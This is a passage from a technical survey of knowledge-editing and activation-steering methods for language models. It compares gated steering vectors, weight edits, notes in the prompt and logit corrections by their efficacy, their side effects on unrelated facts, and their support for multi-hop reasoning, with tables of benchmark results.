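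The gate reuses this edit's fraction (uᵀx)/(uᵀk), which is 1 for the subject's own key. TASK computes the fraction at every token of the query and compares the highest value with a threshold. Each fact has its own threshold, halfway between the lowest value on texts about the subject and the highest value on questions with the same relation but other subjects. If those values are 0.8 and 0.3, the threshold is 0.55. The fraction acts as a graded gate in ROME, but TASK uses it to make a yes-or-no decision about the whole query.

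The decision selects one of the two steering vectors:

h ← h + g · v⁺ + (1 − g) · v⁻

where g is 1 if the gate is open and 0 if it is shut. The write acts at layer 14 in Qwen3-8B, at the last prompt token and every generated token. Zhao and Wu train v⁺, the adopt vector, to make the new object more probable when the prompt contains the note and asks about its subject. They train v⁻, the restrain vector, on questions about other subjects. There the note is also present, and the vector has to make the model's predictions match those it would make without the note. A penalty keeps both vectors short.

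The test used 300 CounterFact facts, one at a time. In table rows that include the note, the prompt also contained it for neighbour questions. The fourth column covers only neighbour questions that the unmodified model answers correctly, and the last column covers all neighbour questions.

| What the model had | Original question | Paraphrases | Neighbours still correct | Neighbours given the new object |
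| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.7% | 1.8% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Vectors alone | 0.7% | 1.7% | 83.9% | 1.5% |
| Note | 91.7% | 88.2% | 67.8% | 39.2% |
| Weight edit | 95.3% | 79.7% | 94.8% | 2.8% |
| Note and weight edit | 99.0% | 96.8% | 50.4% | 52.7% |
| Note and vectors | 99.3% | 96.7% | 81.7% | 7.5% |
| All three | 99.7% | 97.3% | 70.0% | 16.3% |

On their own, the vectors did not change the answers about the edited subject. Together with the note, they raised accuracy on paraphrases by 8.5 points and cut misuse on neighbour questions from 39.2% to 7.5%.

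The weight edit caused very little misuse by itself, but it made misuse worse when Zhao and Wu combined it with the note, probably because the note names the subject. A question about the Louvre normally contains nothing that resembles the Eiffel Tower's key. With the note in the prompt, however, the edited block adds its vector at "Tower" whatever the question is about.

The fall in misuse overstates how well the vectors protect neighbour questions. Of the neighbour questions that Qwen3-8B answered correctly with neither the note nor the vectors, it got 32.2% wrong when given the note, and in 24.3% it gave the new object. With the vectors added, it got 18.3% wrong and gave the new object in 4.8%, so most of the remaining errors were other wrong answers. The restrain vector may have caused many of these, since the model got 16.1% wrong with the vectors alone.

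Zhao and Wu also combine the scores for original questions, paraphrases and preserved neighbours into a harmonic mean, which was 0.811 for the note, 0.893 for the weight edit and 0.919 for the note with vectors. The weight edit scored higher than the note alone because it did much less damage to neighbours.

The benefit of the vectors varied with how often the model already followed the note. In Llama-3.1-8B, which often gave the old answer despite the note, the vectors raised the mean on CounterFact from 0.518 to 0.948. Qwen3-14B already scored 0.923 with the note and gained only 2.2 points. Gemma-3-27B's mean on zsRE fell by 4.6 points, a drop just short of statistical significance.

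### Context-aware decoding with the same notes

Zhao and Wu tested context-aware decoding as a baseline and reported its results as differences from note plus vectors. On CounterFact with Qwen3-8B, it scored 23.4 points lower, which implies a score of about 0.685. By the same calculation, it scored 1.5 to 25 points below the plain note in all five models on both CounterFact and zsRE.

This is expected from the scoring rule when neighbour questions also come with the note, because the contrast amplifies the note's effect on them. On NQ-Swap, where the method did well, the passage is always relevant to the question. Zhao and Wu tuned the strength only on Qwen3-8B, so a poor setting may explain some of the larger deficits on other models.

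### What the gate contributes

Zhao and Wu also tested steering without a gate, adding one general vector that favoured the evidence in the prompt to every query. Misuse on neighbours rose from 39.2% to 43.5%, while accuracy on paraphrases stayed at 88.2%. They conclude that a per-fact gate makes the direction useful. However, this vector also differed from the trained pair, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. Another baseline, CAST, adds a vector only when the model's state resembles a learned condition. Its gate reached an F1 of 0.956 on held-out queries, yet its mean was about 0.815, hardly better than the note alone. When its gate is shut, CAST does nothing to reduce the misuse that the note itself causes. The restrain vector handles those cases, and it probably matters as much as the gate.

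The vectors contain little information about individual facts. When Zhao and Wu gave every fact the average vector of all 300 pairs but kept each fact's own gate, the mean was 0.909, not clearly different from 0.919. An average over 300 unrelated facts can hardly encode that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, so it must encode something like "use the note" or "disregard the note". Farahani and colleagues used the same kind of vector to switch models between copying and recall.

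The gate has a larger effect when the system has to find the right note among many. Here the prompt contained the two best matches from a keyword search over 300 stored facts, or only those of the two that passed the gate:

| What the model had | Paraphrases | Neighbours still correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both search results | 83.3% | 64.9% |
| Both results and one weight change for all 300 facts | 93.2% | 51.3% |
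| Results that pass the gate | 82.2% | 96.9% |
| Results that pass the gate, with vectors | 89.3% | 96.9% |
| Results that pass the gate, with their own weight edits | 89.7% | 94.7% |

Filtering the notes restored nearly all the neighbour answers and cost about one point on paraphrases. With 3,000 stored facts, the mean for plain search fell from 0.782 to 0.731, while filtered notes with vectors went from 0.950 to 0.926. Once the gate had chosen the notes, vectors and weight edits helped about equally, and using both together added nothing. (The weight edits did help on questions that chain several facts.)

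A gate built on the subject's key can't separate several facts about the same subject, because the key identifies the subject of a question but not the relation. In a library with several facts about each subject, filtering made the text-only system slightly worse than plain search, by 1.9 points in Qwen3-8B and 5.0 in Llama-3.1-8B. The gate also did poorly on questions about past conversations, which rarely repeat the subject's name. Filtered notes led to 39 correct answers out of 128, compared with 96 for the five best search results. Zhao and Wu then built a gate that compares meanings instead. With it, Qwen3-8B answered 32.8% of the questions in LoCoMo, a test based on long dialogues, and adding vectors raised this to 34.2%. When given the whole conversation, the model answered 60.3%.

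When the library kept both the old and the new note for a fact, adding the vectors lowered Llama's accuracy on revised facts from 70.0% to 41.3%, because the adopt vectors for both notes were active. Accuracy reached 96.0% once the system retired the old note and its vectors together.

### Why one write holds a fact and another does not

TASK's steering vectors neither contradict nor confirm Jumle's result. The note was always present during training, so a short vector only had to make the model copy the object, not encode the object itself. The 1.7% accuracy without the note is therefore expected, and it doesn't show what a vector could hold if trained to replace the note.

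The weight edit is the more informative comparison because a rank-one edit at the subject's token is equivalent to a gated write to the residual stream at that token. With no note in the prompt, the edited model gave the new answer to 95.3% of the original questions and 79.7% of paraphrases. A vector in the residual stream can therefore hold a fact well enough for the model to answer questions about it.

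According to Huang, a comparison of activation edits has to specify how the researchers found the direction, how the edit transforms the state, and at which layers and positions it acts. The two writes differ in all of these, and neither study varied them one at a time. Their tests also differ, since a CounterFact question is a direct request for the object, while Jumle's prompts required the model to work a name into a longer reply. But the unmodified model had no competing name for the user's dog, which should have made Jumle's facts easier to install.

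Faulty gating, meaning a wrong decision about which conversations to modify, cannot explain the gap. Jumle's program computes its gates in a separate run without any write, so the decision is the same at every strength. At α = 2, at least 86% of replies mentioned the fact, so the gate must have been open for those. With the same gates at α = 1, at most 15% of replies used the fact cleanly. Gating determines how much a write disturbs other questions, but it adds nothing to the vector's content.

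Optimisation probably explains a large part of the difference. Before the main study, Jumle tried layers 4 to 23 of the smaller model and found fact-specific effects only in the last five, so moving the recorded shift to an earlier layer would not have been enough. A follow-up experiment on two small Qwen models tested the subject's position by copying the residual stream from a prompt that named the dog Pepper into one that named it Rocky. Copying at "dog" in the question recovered none of the difference between the two answers at any layer, whereas copying at the name's position recovered all of it until the late layers. When a fact is in the prompt, the model evidently reads it from where it is stated, so there is nothing to record at the subject's position. Optimisation can still find a vector that works there, as in ROME and TASK. The comparison is imperfect because "Rocky" remained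 in the prompt and could compete with the copied state.

Averaging does not necessarily make a vector ineffective. Wang and colleagues extracted a single direction from the outputs of a trained LoRA adapter and added it unconditionally. On a task about functions, the direction matched the adapter when they applied it in early layers, although its results varied more and generalised less well. Training had already put the useful content into the adapter's outputs, whereas Jumle averaged the by-products of an ordinary conversation.

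Position also matters, because an edit at the subject's token in an early layer leaves the later layers to retrieve the attribute when the question calls for it. The fraction in ROME's formula makes the write small at tokens that don't resemble the subject, including most tokens of the reply. Jumle computes its gate once for the user's whole text and then writes at every position, which makes loops more likely. The depth of Jumle's writes adds to the problem, because Xie and colleagues found that the subject's position affects the answer mainly in early layers, and in the 2B model at most four layers follow Jumle's first write.

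An edit doesn't have to be made at the subject's position if it is trained to produce the answer. RILKE changes the state from which the model predicts each token, and on Llama it still handled most paraphrases. However, its module computes a different change for each state, unlike Jumle's fixed vector. Training for the answer therefore seems to matter most, while position affects how flexibly the model can use the result. A firmer ranking would require testing recorded and optimised vectors at both positions, using Jumle's 12 facts and the same scoring.

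### No direct test of all three run-time corrections

Eleven searches of arXiv and the web found no study that applies an edit to the residual stream, a logit bias and token forcing to the same facts in the same models. *CoRect* comes closest. It compares an edit to internal states with context-aware decoding and with forcing its chosen token, but its decoding baseline contrasts two sets of predictions instead of adding a fixed bias to a known answer, and its target comes from a retrieved passage. *On the Tip of the Tongue* edits only the final state. Zhao and Wu's experiment covers notes, weight edits, vectors and contrastive decoding, but not forced tokens or a bias on the correct answer.

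A direct test would have to give each method the same answer and the same gate, let the model write freely, and then check the rest of the name, the sentences that follow and the neighbour questions. Scoring only the first token would reveal little, because a large enough bias and forcing both guarantee that token.

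## Measurements of damage to unrelated behaviour

Most locality scores come from neighbour questions, such as which city the Louvre is in after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location. These questions can reveal serious damage (Zhao and Wu's model misused its note on 39.2% of them), but they cover only one kind of side effect. Other experiments measure predictions that need the same word, the whole probability distribution, the internal state or the quality of longer text. Many of these experiments study weight edits, so their results apply to run-time writes only by analogy, unless both kinds of edit put the same vector in the same place.

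### Other contexts that need the same token

An edit that suppresses "Paris" in one sentence may also suppress it in sentences where it is the right word. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, measured this for weight edits that stop a model from reciting memorised text. Their task has no replacement fact, but the mechanism is similar to ROME's. Output vector editing (OVE) finds a few feed-forward patterns that promote the next word of the memorised passage and changes their output vectors to oppose it.

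Each change should lower one token's score and leave all the others alone. With a large vocabulary no vector can do this exactly, so OVE uses the least-squares solution

Δ = δ (UᵀU)⁻¹ w

where δ is the requested change in score, w is the token's unembedding row and U is the whole unembedding matrix. The token then receives only a fraction c = wᵀ(UᵀU)⁻¹w of the requested change, and other tokens' scores move too. Averaged over the vocabulary, c is the length of the vector divided by the number of tokens, which is about 8% for OLMo-7B (4,096 divided by 50,304). To compensate, Hakimi and colleagues aim to turn each pattern's contribution into one 20 times as large in the opposite direction. This reverses the contribution for any token with c above 1/21, or 4.8%.

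One experiment measured this damage by collecting other passages in which the unedited model correctly predicted one of the edited tokens, then counting how many of those predictions became wrong after editing. In one severe example, the text named the law firms "Stewarts Law, Quinn Emanuel and Mishcon", and the next word was "de". An edit meant for a different passage cut the probability of "de" from 93% to almost zero.

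More effective edits tended to do more damage to unrelated behaviour. When OVE edited the position in each passage with the most predicted suppression for a given size of edit, 50.0% of the passages remained recoverable and 10.7% of the other predictions broke. When it edited the position with the rarest token, 80.8% of the passages remained recoverable, but only 0.9% of the other predictions broke.

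CounterFact's neighbour prompts are a version of this test, because the old object is still the right answer to them. But they all share the edited fact's relation, so the test is narrow. After an edit to the tower's location, for example, they don't test whether the model can still complete "The capital of France is".

### Shifts in the whole distribution

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares all the next-token probabilities before and after an edit:

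KL = Σ p(w) · ln(p(w) / q(w))

Here p is the distribution before the edit, q is the one after it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a model is asked which city the Louvre is in, and originally assigns 90% to "Paris", 8% to "Lyon" and 2% to "Rome". An edit changes these to 60%, 5% and 35%. The three terms are 0.365, 0.038 and −0.057, so the divergence is about 0.345. Greedy decoding still produces "Paris", so a test that checks only the top answer finds no damage, but sampling now produces "Rome" in about a third of runs. If the edit had instead changed the probabilities to 89%, 8% and 3%, the divergence would be only 0.002.

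Hakimi and colleagues measured the average divergence on random passages. The table shows their results for 634 memorised passages in OLMo-7B, with a separate edit for each passage. REVS, an earlier method, edits the same kind of vector and uses about 376 updates per passage.

| Method | Passages still recoverable | Same-token predictions broken | Average KL on random passages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
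| OVE, up to 5 vector updates | 24.5% | 19.3% | 0.0004 |
| OVE, up to 20 vector updates | 2.1% | 53.3% | 0.0023 |
| REVS | 32.0% | 4.1% | 0.0001 |
| Activation steering | 28.4% | 7.8% | 0.0682 |

With 20 updates, OVE broke more than half of the same-token predictions, but its divergence on random passages was about as small as in the harmless example above. The edited token rarely appears in random passages. If an edit causes a divergence of 2 in one context out of a thousand and changes nothing else, the average divergence is 0.002.

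Activation steering, the only method in the table that intervenes at run time, had a divergence about 160 times that of OVE with five updates and produced more repetitive text. Its vector is the average state for memorised prefixes minus the average for ordinary Wikipedia passages, and the method subtracts half of this vector after a late layer, whatever the text is about. A gate that turned steering off for random passages would reduce the divergence there to zero, so the large value mostly reflects the lack of a gate.

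One variant of OVE comes closer to correcting a fact, because it promotes the model's second-ranked token instead of suppressing the top-ranked one. It broke only 9.0% of same-token predictions, but its divergence was about 15 times that of suppression with the same number of updates. In 9.2% of its outputs, a single token filled at least half of the 20 positions, compared with 1.0% for suppression.

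The ranking of methods also depended on the model. In Llama-2-7B, REVS had a divergence of 1.06 and lowered accuracy on three benchmarks by 4 to 9 points, while OVE with five updates had a divergence of 0.002 and left accuracy almost unchanged.

### Edits that accumulate

In another experiment, Hakimi and colleagues applied 100 edits to OLMo-7B one after another without restoring the weights, and tested the same edits in three different orders. With OVE limited to five updates per edit, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.6 by an average of 1.3 after 50 edits. After 100 edits, it had risen by 1.5 in one order, 49 in another and 108 in the third. With up to 20 updates per edit, the largest increase was 747. REVS never raised perplexity by more than 2.6, but it left an average of 26% of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7% for OVE with up to five updates and 0.3% with up to 20.

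A method that makes fewer updates per edit can still change the weights more. After 100 edits, OVE, with five updates per edit, had moved the weights about four times as far from their original values as REVS, which used hundreds.

These results are for weight editing, where every edit stays in the weights. Run-time modules such as RILKE's do not change the weights, and each acts only when its gate opens. They can still interfere with each other if several gates open on the same query, as Zhao and Wu found when a fact's old and new vectors were active together.

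### How far the internal state moves

*SUIT* (Park, Kim and Jo, 2025) compared the internal states of Llama-3-8B before and after 1,000 weight edits from CounterFact. In an ordinary news paragraph, the states generally changed most at the last token of names, such as "ner" in "Donner", which is the position that ROME-style methods edit. Feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token also changed for unedited facts.

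Much of this happens because many subjects share features. In the earlier toy example, the Louvre received 29% of the tower's edit because both keys were large in a coordinate common to famous buildings. SUIT estimates such shared directions from the keys of 10,000 entities and removes them from the edited subject's key before computing the edit. In the toy example, that would reduce the Louvre's share to zero.

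On neighbour questions, the shared directions accounted for 68% of the squared size of MEMIT's disturbance in the first edited layer, 81% of AlphaEdit's and 2% of SUIT's. SUIT's low figure follows almost directly from how the method works. The share of neighbour answers preserved is more independent evidence. It was 74.2% after SUIT's edits and 31.0% after AlphaEdit's, with little difference in efficacy or generality.

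Park and colleagues also tested adding vectors to the residual stream at run time. They took the vector that the usual optimisation finds for each edit, split it into a part along two directions that SUIT had identified and a remainder, and added each part separately. The first part contained 24% of the squared length and gave the new answer an average probability of 67%. The remainder gave it 59%. A vector about half the usual length can therefore produce many of the new answers, but the test did not measure whether it also did less damage.

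Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, traced the effect of weight edits through the later layers by measuring how much each block adds to the answer's logit. In GPT-2 XL, the block that ROME had edited added 4.55 to the new answer's logit, 35 times the 0.13 that the same block added to the original answer's logit in the unedited model. Attention blocks in later layers also contributed much more after the edit. In Llama-3.2-3B, the edited layer's contribution rose modestly, and attention contributions rose sharply only in layers 19 to 21.

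Holmov and colleagues conclude that later attention reads too much from the edited subject, which suppresses the original answer without erasing it. They found that setting the same entries of the edited matrix (about 10%) to zero for every edit made GPT-2 XL prefer the original answer again for 82% of edits not used to choose those entries. This also removed the excess attention contributions.

The measurements don't show that the attention weights increased, because a head that gives "Tower" the same weight as before will pass on more if the vector there is larger. The evidence from Llama is also weaker. After editing, the new answers were still more probable than the old ones, but their average probability was only 0.02%.

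An edit can affect other facts if a prompt mentions the edited subject in passing. For example, after an edit that places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the prompt "From the Eiffel Tower she walked to the Louvre, in the city of" gives later attention layers a strong signal for "Rome". Holmov and colleagues cite earlier work that linked errors on unrelated facts with excessive attention to edited subjects. Writing the same vector at the same position at run time should have the same effect on such a prompt, because the later layers receive the same state.

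Their perplexity results don't carry over in this way, because a gated write wouldn't affect Wikipedia text unless its gate opened by mistake. Single ROME edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity on that text from 17.8 to an average of 44.5. The number of edits also didn't reliably predict the damage. A batch of 1,000 MEMIT edits raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity only to 17.9. In Llama, MEMIT raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.8, while single ROME edits raised it only to 9.6.

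### Stronger edits

In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found a run-time edit that seemed to become stronger without doing more damage. The experiment used a 12-layer model that follows the design of GPT-2 small. Oskin multiplied the activation of one feed-forward unit or attention channel by 2, 4 or 8 at the position being predicted, and recorded how far three sets of tokens moved: those the component normally promotes, those other components promote, and a random set.

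Multiplying the component's output by 2, 4 and 8 moved its own tokens by a median of 0.30, 0.89 and 1.77, while the tokens of other components barely moved at any strength. Stronger edits moved the same tokens further without reaching a wider set. The increase is roughly what the algebra predicts, since the three multipliers add one, three and seven extra copies of the component's output.

In other experiments in the same paper, damage did increase with the strength of the edit. Oskin installed the rule "after token A, say token B" in a little-used unit by editing its weights. At the lowest effective strength, B rose from rank 578 to rank 1 after A, and the loss on unseen text increased from 3.173 to 3.181. At 16 times that strength, the edit worked no better, but the loss was about 50% higher than in the unedited model, which raised perplexity from about 24 to about 117. For vectors written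 in random directions, the increase in loss grew roughly with the square of the vector's length.

The effect on other positions also depended on the depth of the write. Oskin wrote vectors at 10% of positions, each a tenth as long as the typical residual state, and measured how much the other positions changed. The change elsewhere was 40% as large as the change at the written positions for writes before the first layer, but only 4% as large for writes before the last layer. A late write therefore disturbs less of the surrounding text, but the same spread between positions carries a new fact from "Tower" to the end of the prompt.

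In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of whole passages. They steered four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3-8B, towards ten topics such as coffee and yoga. Each model wrote 30-token completions of open-ended prompts. An intervention counted as successful if the topic word appeared. A Llama model separately scored the text for grammar, consistency and relevance to the prompt. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.71 to 0.94, depending on the steered model.

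As edit strength increased, success rose and then levelled off, and at high strength every method made the models repeat themselves. On one prompt, Gemma-2-2B wrote a sensible sentence about yoga retreats in Costa Rica after an edit 0.6 times the length of the original state. On another prompt, it repeated "Yoga" to the end of the output after an edit of 0.7. An ordinary steering vector at 1.3 produced a loop of "initially", which was unrelated to the topic.

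The best methods edited activations along directions taken from the unembedding, either directly or through a fitted linear map. They put the topic word into about 50–60% of outputs while the text stayed nearly as coherent as unedited text. Asking for the topic in the prompt gave a better balance of success and coherence. The experiment involved no facts, and it is easier to fit a topic such as yoga into a response to an open-ended prompt than to fit a wrong answer to a question with only one right answer.

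Oskin's results seem to disagree with those of Bhalla and colleagues, probably because they measured different things and made edits of different sizes. Oskin's gain experiment changed one component at one position and looked at selected tokens in the next prediction. Bhalla and colleagues changed the state by up to 1.3 times its own length and let errors build up over 30 tokens.

Normalisation alone makes large writes disproportionately disruptive. If a write is perpendicular to the stream and s times as long, normalisation multiplies everything already there by 1/√(1 + s²). The loss is 0.5% at s = 0.1, 18% at 0.7 and 39% at 1.3. For small writes it is close to s²/2, which may partly explain why the damage Oskin measured grew with the square of the length.

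### Fixed biases and forced tokens

None of these five papers measures how a fixed logit bias or a forced token affects fluency, repetition or later contradictions, so they don't show that either method is harmless. Sun found that a learned logit adapter mostly changed function words. This is a reason for caution about editing logits, but the result may not apply to a fixed bias or a forced token, because an adapter can change any token at any step.

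The divergence for a bias does follow from the formulas. If a token has probability p and receives a bias b, then

KL = ln(1 − p + p · exp(b)) − p · b

Suppose a bias of 3 on "Rome" stays in place throughout a passage where the word would normally have a probability of 0.1% at each step. The bias raises the probability to about 2%, and the divergence is 0.016 per step. A sampled text of 100 tokens would then contain "Rome" about twice on average, whereas the unbiased model would use it once in ten such texts. Removing the bias after the model gives its answer prevents this.

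Forcing a token makes the divergence at that step infinite, because the probability of every other token drops to zero. This divergence does not measure the quality of the later text. A useful test would have to let the model continue and count repetitions, grammatical errors and statements that contradict the forced answer.

### What locality scores can miss

An edit that damages one in five related facts still has an 11% chance of passing all ten of its neighbour prompts in CounterFact, assuming the prompts are a random sample of those facts. Averaging over thousands of edits removes most of this noise, but the prompts for each edit still cover only one relation.

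CounterFact's scoring rule can also miss an error because it compares only the old object with the new one. If, after an edit to the Eiffel Tower's location, the model assigns probabilities of 70% to "Lyon", 20% to "Paris" and 10% to "Rome" as the Louvre's city, the prompt passes even though the model now answers "Lyon". Checking the top answer would catch this error, but it would miss the earlier case in which "Rome" rose from 2% to 35%.

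Short outputs conceal a great deal more. After 1,000 zsRE edits to GPT-J, Park and colleagues checked how often the model's answers to unrelated questions still began with the same tokens as before:

| Opening tokens that must match | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 77.9% | 94.4% | 99.3% |
| 2 | 77.7% | 94.1% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 30.8% | 50.5% | 70.4% |
| 4 | 23.2% | 41.6% | 61.6% |

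When the test compares only the first token of each answer before and after editing, AlphaEdit seems to leave nearly every answer intact, but when it compares the first four, more than half have changed. Requiring more tokens to match can only lower the score, and a harmless rewording counts as a change. Still, the sudden drop at the third token suggests that the first two were often generic openings that any edited model would reproduce.

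General benchmarks are an even weaker check on individual facts. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit's 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B changed 69% of the neighbour answers, but the model's average score on six general language tests fell only from 63.4 to 62.2.

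## Tests of reasoning from the corrected fact

An edit that changes a fact should also change whatever follows from it. Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as Prime Minister of the UK in July 2024, so a model trained on older text needs a correction. Asking the corrected model who became Prime Minister that month tests only efficacy. Asking who the new Prime Minister's spouse is also tests reasoning, because the model has to connect the office to Keir Starmer and then Starmer to his wife, Victoria. A model that still relies on the old fact may name Sunak's wife, Akshata Murty. A model may also answer "Keir Starmer", repeating the corrected fact instead of naming his spouse.

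The intermediate name appears in neither the question nor the expected answer. Whether the model can use it depends on what the correction leaves for the second step to read:

| Correction | If the model answers at once | If the model first writes out who holds the office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logit bias, token forcing or a write to the final state | Nothing useful | The name, as ordinary text |
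| Write at a middle layer | The altered state, in the layers above the write | The altered state and the name |
| Weight edit | The altered state wherever the edit acts | The altered state and the name |
| Note in the prompt | The note, from the first layer up | The note and the name |

When a question asks for the spouse of the person named in the corrected fact, a logit bias toward "Keir" can't help a model that answers immediately, because it only makes the model more likely to name Keir instead of his spouse. DISCO's cap on the edit's target guards against this error. An activation edit at a middle layer has to come early enough for the layers above it to look up the spouse. Once the model has written Keir's name, later tokens can attend to it through the key-value cache.

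### Notes and weight edits on chained facts

Zhao and Wu tested TASK, their combination of notes, weight edits and steering vectors, on 200 MQuAKE items with three wordings each. They supplied only the edited facts, so the model had to provide any other links itself. These are the results for Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off:

| What the model had | New answer (correct) | Old answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
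| Nothing | 2.8% | 27.5% |
| Weight edits | 5.5% | 14.3% |
| Notes | 69.0% | 6.5% |
| Notes with adopt and restrain vectors | 62.2% | 9.2% |
| Notes with adopt vectors only | 69.3% | 6.3% |
| Notes and weight edits | 76.8% | 3.2% |
| Notes, weight edits and adopt vectors | 76.5% | 3.0% |

The same kind of weight edit had worked on nearly all of CounterFact's direct questions. The fall to 5.5% is probably due in part to the model's limited ability to chain facts, since it gave the old answer to only 27.5% of the questions without any edits. After the weight edits, it gave the old answer about half as often but rarely gave the new one.

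Another possible cause is that a rank-one edit acts mainly at the subject's tokens. In the WALL-E item described earlier, one edit concerns the University of Glasgow, which does not appear in the question, so that edit has no obvious token to act on. A note adds the university's name to the prompt, which may be why the weight edits added only 2.7 points on their own but 7.8 when combined with the notes. Zhao and Wu did not test this explanation.

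The restrain vectors failed for a related reason. Because the question doesn't mention the university, the gate for that note stays shut, and the restrain vector suppresses a note the model needs. Zhao and Wu use only the adopt vectors on chained questions, so the system has to identify which questions are chained.

Adding both weight edits and adopt vectors to the notes raised accuracy by 33.8 points in Llama-3.1-8B and 36.0 in Phi-4, but by only 1.2 in Qwen3-14B, a gain that could be due to chance. In Qwen3-8B, the weight edits accounted for the whole gain. The comparisons for the other models don't separate the effects of the two, and in Llama, which often didn't use the notes, the adopt vectors may have contributed much more.

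### Checking each step as the model writes it

A different approach has the model write out its reasoning and corrects the steps along the way. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *DeepEdit*, built an early method of this kind, which works in a loop:

1. The model writes one reasoning step from what it learned in training.
2. The program retrieves the stored new facts closest in meaning to that step and adds them as candidates.
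3. The same model checks each candidate against four constraints. A step must not repeat an earlier one or contradict a new fact, and it must fit the previous step and bear on the question.
4. The program continues from the best valid candidate, preferring new facts to the model's own step, until the model finds an answer.

If the model writes "The Prime Minister is Rishi Sunak", the program can retrieve the fact about Starmer, reject the model's sentence as a contradiction and continue from that fact. This method is similar to token forcing, but it replaces whole sentences and requires access only to the model's text.

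The table compares DeepEdit with MeLLo, the earlier sub-question method. The store held the edits from 100 items at a time. MQuAKE-3K is a commonly used sample of 3,000 items. MQuAKE-Hard has 429 items, each with four steps and four edited facts.

| Model | MeLLo, 3K | DeepEdit, 3K | MeLLo, Hard | DeepEdit, Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 16.3% | 27.6% | 1.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 29.9% | 47.2% | 3.7% | 51.3% |
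| text-davinci-003 | 32.2% | 49.1% | 4.7% | 52.0% |

DeepEdit's gains depended on the model, which both writes the text and checks it against the constraints. GPT-3.5 classified more than 90% of test pairs correctly when checking the constraints, and Llama around 80%. When the store held the edits from all items, DeepEdit's lead over MeLLo on the 3K set shrank to 0.4 points with Llama but stayed at 18 points with GPT-3.5. When none of the stored facts affected the answer, DeepEdit lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy only slightly, from 55.7% to 55.5%.

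### Right answers by another route

All four steps of a Hard item use edited facts, so DeepEdit can take the entire chain from its store. The model never has to combine a new fact with one it learned in training, as it must to find the Prime Minister's spouse. The high scores on this set are evidence of good retrieval and checking, but they provide little evidence about whether the model can combine new facts with learned ones.

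Notes can also let a model answer correctly without doing the reasoning. In the WALL-E item, a model could get the right answer, Beijing, by naming the only city in its notes. The spouse question avoids this problem because the note doesn't contain the answer. However, a correction that merely makes "Starmer" more probable also favours "Victoria Starmer" over "Akshata Murty", since the Starmers share a surname.

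A wrong answer can also have more than one cause. The model may correctly name Starmer as the office holder but lack information about whom he married, or the expected answer may itself be wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that in 998 of the 3,000 items in MQuAKE-3K, an edit from another item changes the correct answer when all the edits share one store. GPT-3.5 with DeepEdit scored 60.1% on the other 2,002 items, compared with 47.2% on the full set.

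A test can rule out some of these shortcuts by keeping the corrected fact and changing the facts around it. If the model is reasoning from the correction, its answer should change accordingly.

### One choice or a reusable condition

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *From Target Selection to Condition Reuse*, applied this kind of test to tool use. Qwen3.5-27B read a history that set a condition, such as the permissions a user profile granted, and ended with an initial action. It then received a menu listing the cost and required permissions of eight services, and had to call a tool with the cheapest service the profile allowed. User profiles A and B led to different choices. Half of the 32 test worlds used permissions, and the other half used arrival times and connections.

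Sun and Kazakov gave the model a history that stated profile A and trained a vector to make the model choose as if the history had stated profile B. They added the vector once, at one token of the initial action, after the 61st of the model's 64 blocks. They removed it before the model received the menu, so it could influence later tokens only through what the last three blocks had stored. They trained each vector on eight menus and rewarded only the identifier of the correct service.

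The table gives the number of correct responses out of 128, scored against profile B. In the recombined menus, familiar identifiers have different costs and permissions. The last column covers a separate yes-or-no question, asked with the familiar menus, about a service that only one of the two profiles allows.

| What the model had | Choice, familiar menus | Choice, recombined menus | Is this service allowed? |
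| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Profile A | 35 | 37 | 24 |
| Profile A and the vector | 119 | 30 | 24 |
| Profile A, then a text update to B | 65 | 65 | 96 |
| Profile B from the start | 55 | 63 | 103 |

The vector controlled the model's choice on familiar menus but did not make the model apply profile B elsewhere. On recombined menus, the model chose the identifier rewarded in training in 33 cases with the vector and 6 without it, although that identifier was never correct there. The vector did not change a single token in the model's answers about whether a service was allowed. A second set of vectors, trained on differently varied menus, gave similar results.

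The controls show that the model could use profile B in all three tests, though far from perfectly. On familiar menus, the vector scored 119, while stating profile B from the start scored only 55. A vector that only informed the model of the new profile should have done about as well as stating it, so training had probably tied the vector to particular identifiers. Poor training doesn't explain the failure on recombined menus, because even the 44 vectors that had learned all eight of their menus perfectly lowered accuracy there, from 37 to 25 out of 88.

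Changing the output format made little difference, and the vectors still raised accuracy by 57–61 points when the model had to give its choice in plain JSON. But they didn't help when it had to judge whether a given service was the cheapest one allowed. That question was hard even with profile B in the history, so Sun and Kazakov looked for cases in which both controls had answered every yes-or-no question correctly. In the 27 cases they found, the vector changed the choice in every format but didn't correct any of the judgments.

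The model evidently read the condition mostly from state that the late vector couldn't change. Sun and Kazakov replaced everything the first 61 blocks had stored with the state from a history that contained the other condition. This raised the number of correct answers about what was allowed from 94 to 408 out of 512. In the permission worlds, it corrected all 256 answers. The replaced state made up 95% of what the model had stored, so the result shows only roughly where the condition was stored.

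An earlier edit came closer to giving the model a fact it could use. In this test, the history described two profiles before stating which was active. Sun and Kazakov replaced the residual stream at the tokens listing one profile's permissions with the values it would have had under different permissions. At block 15, this corrected 50 of 64 judgments when the edited profile was active. When the other profile was active, 63 of 64 judgments stayed correct, so the edit mainly affected judgments that depended on the changed fact. The same replacement at blocks 31 and 47 corrected none of the 64.

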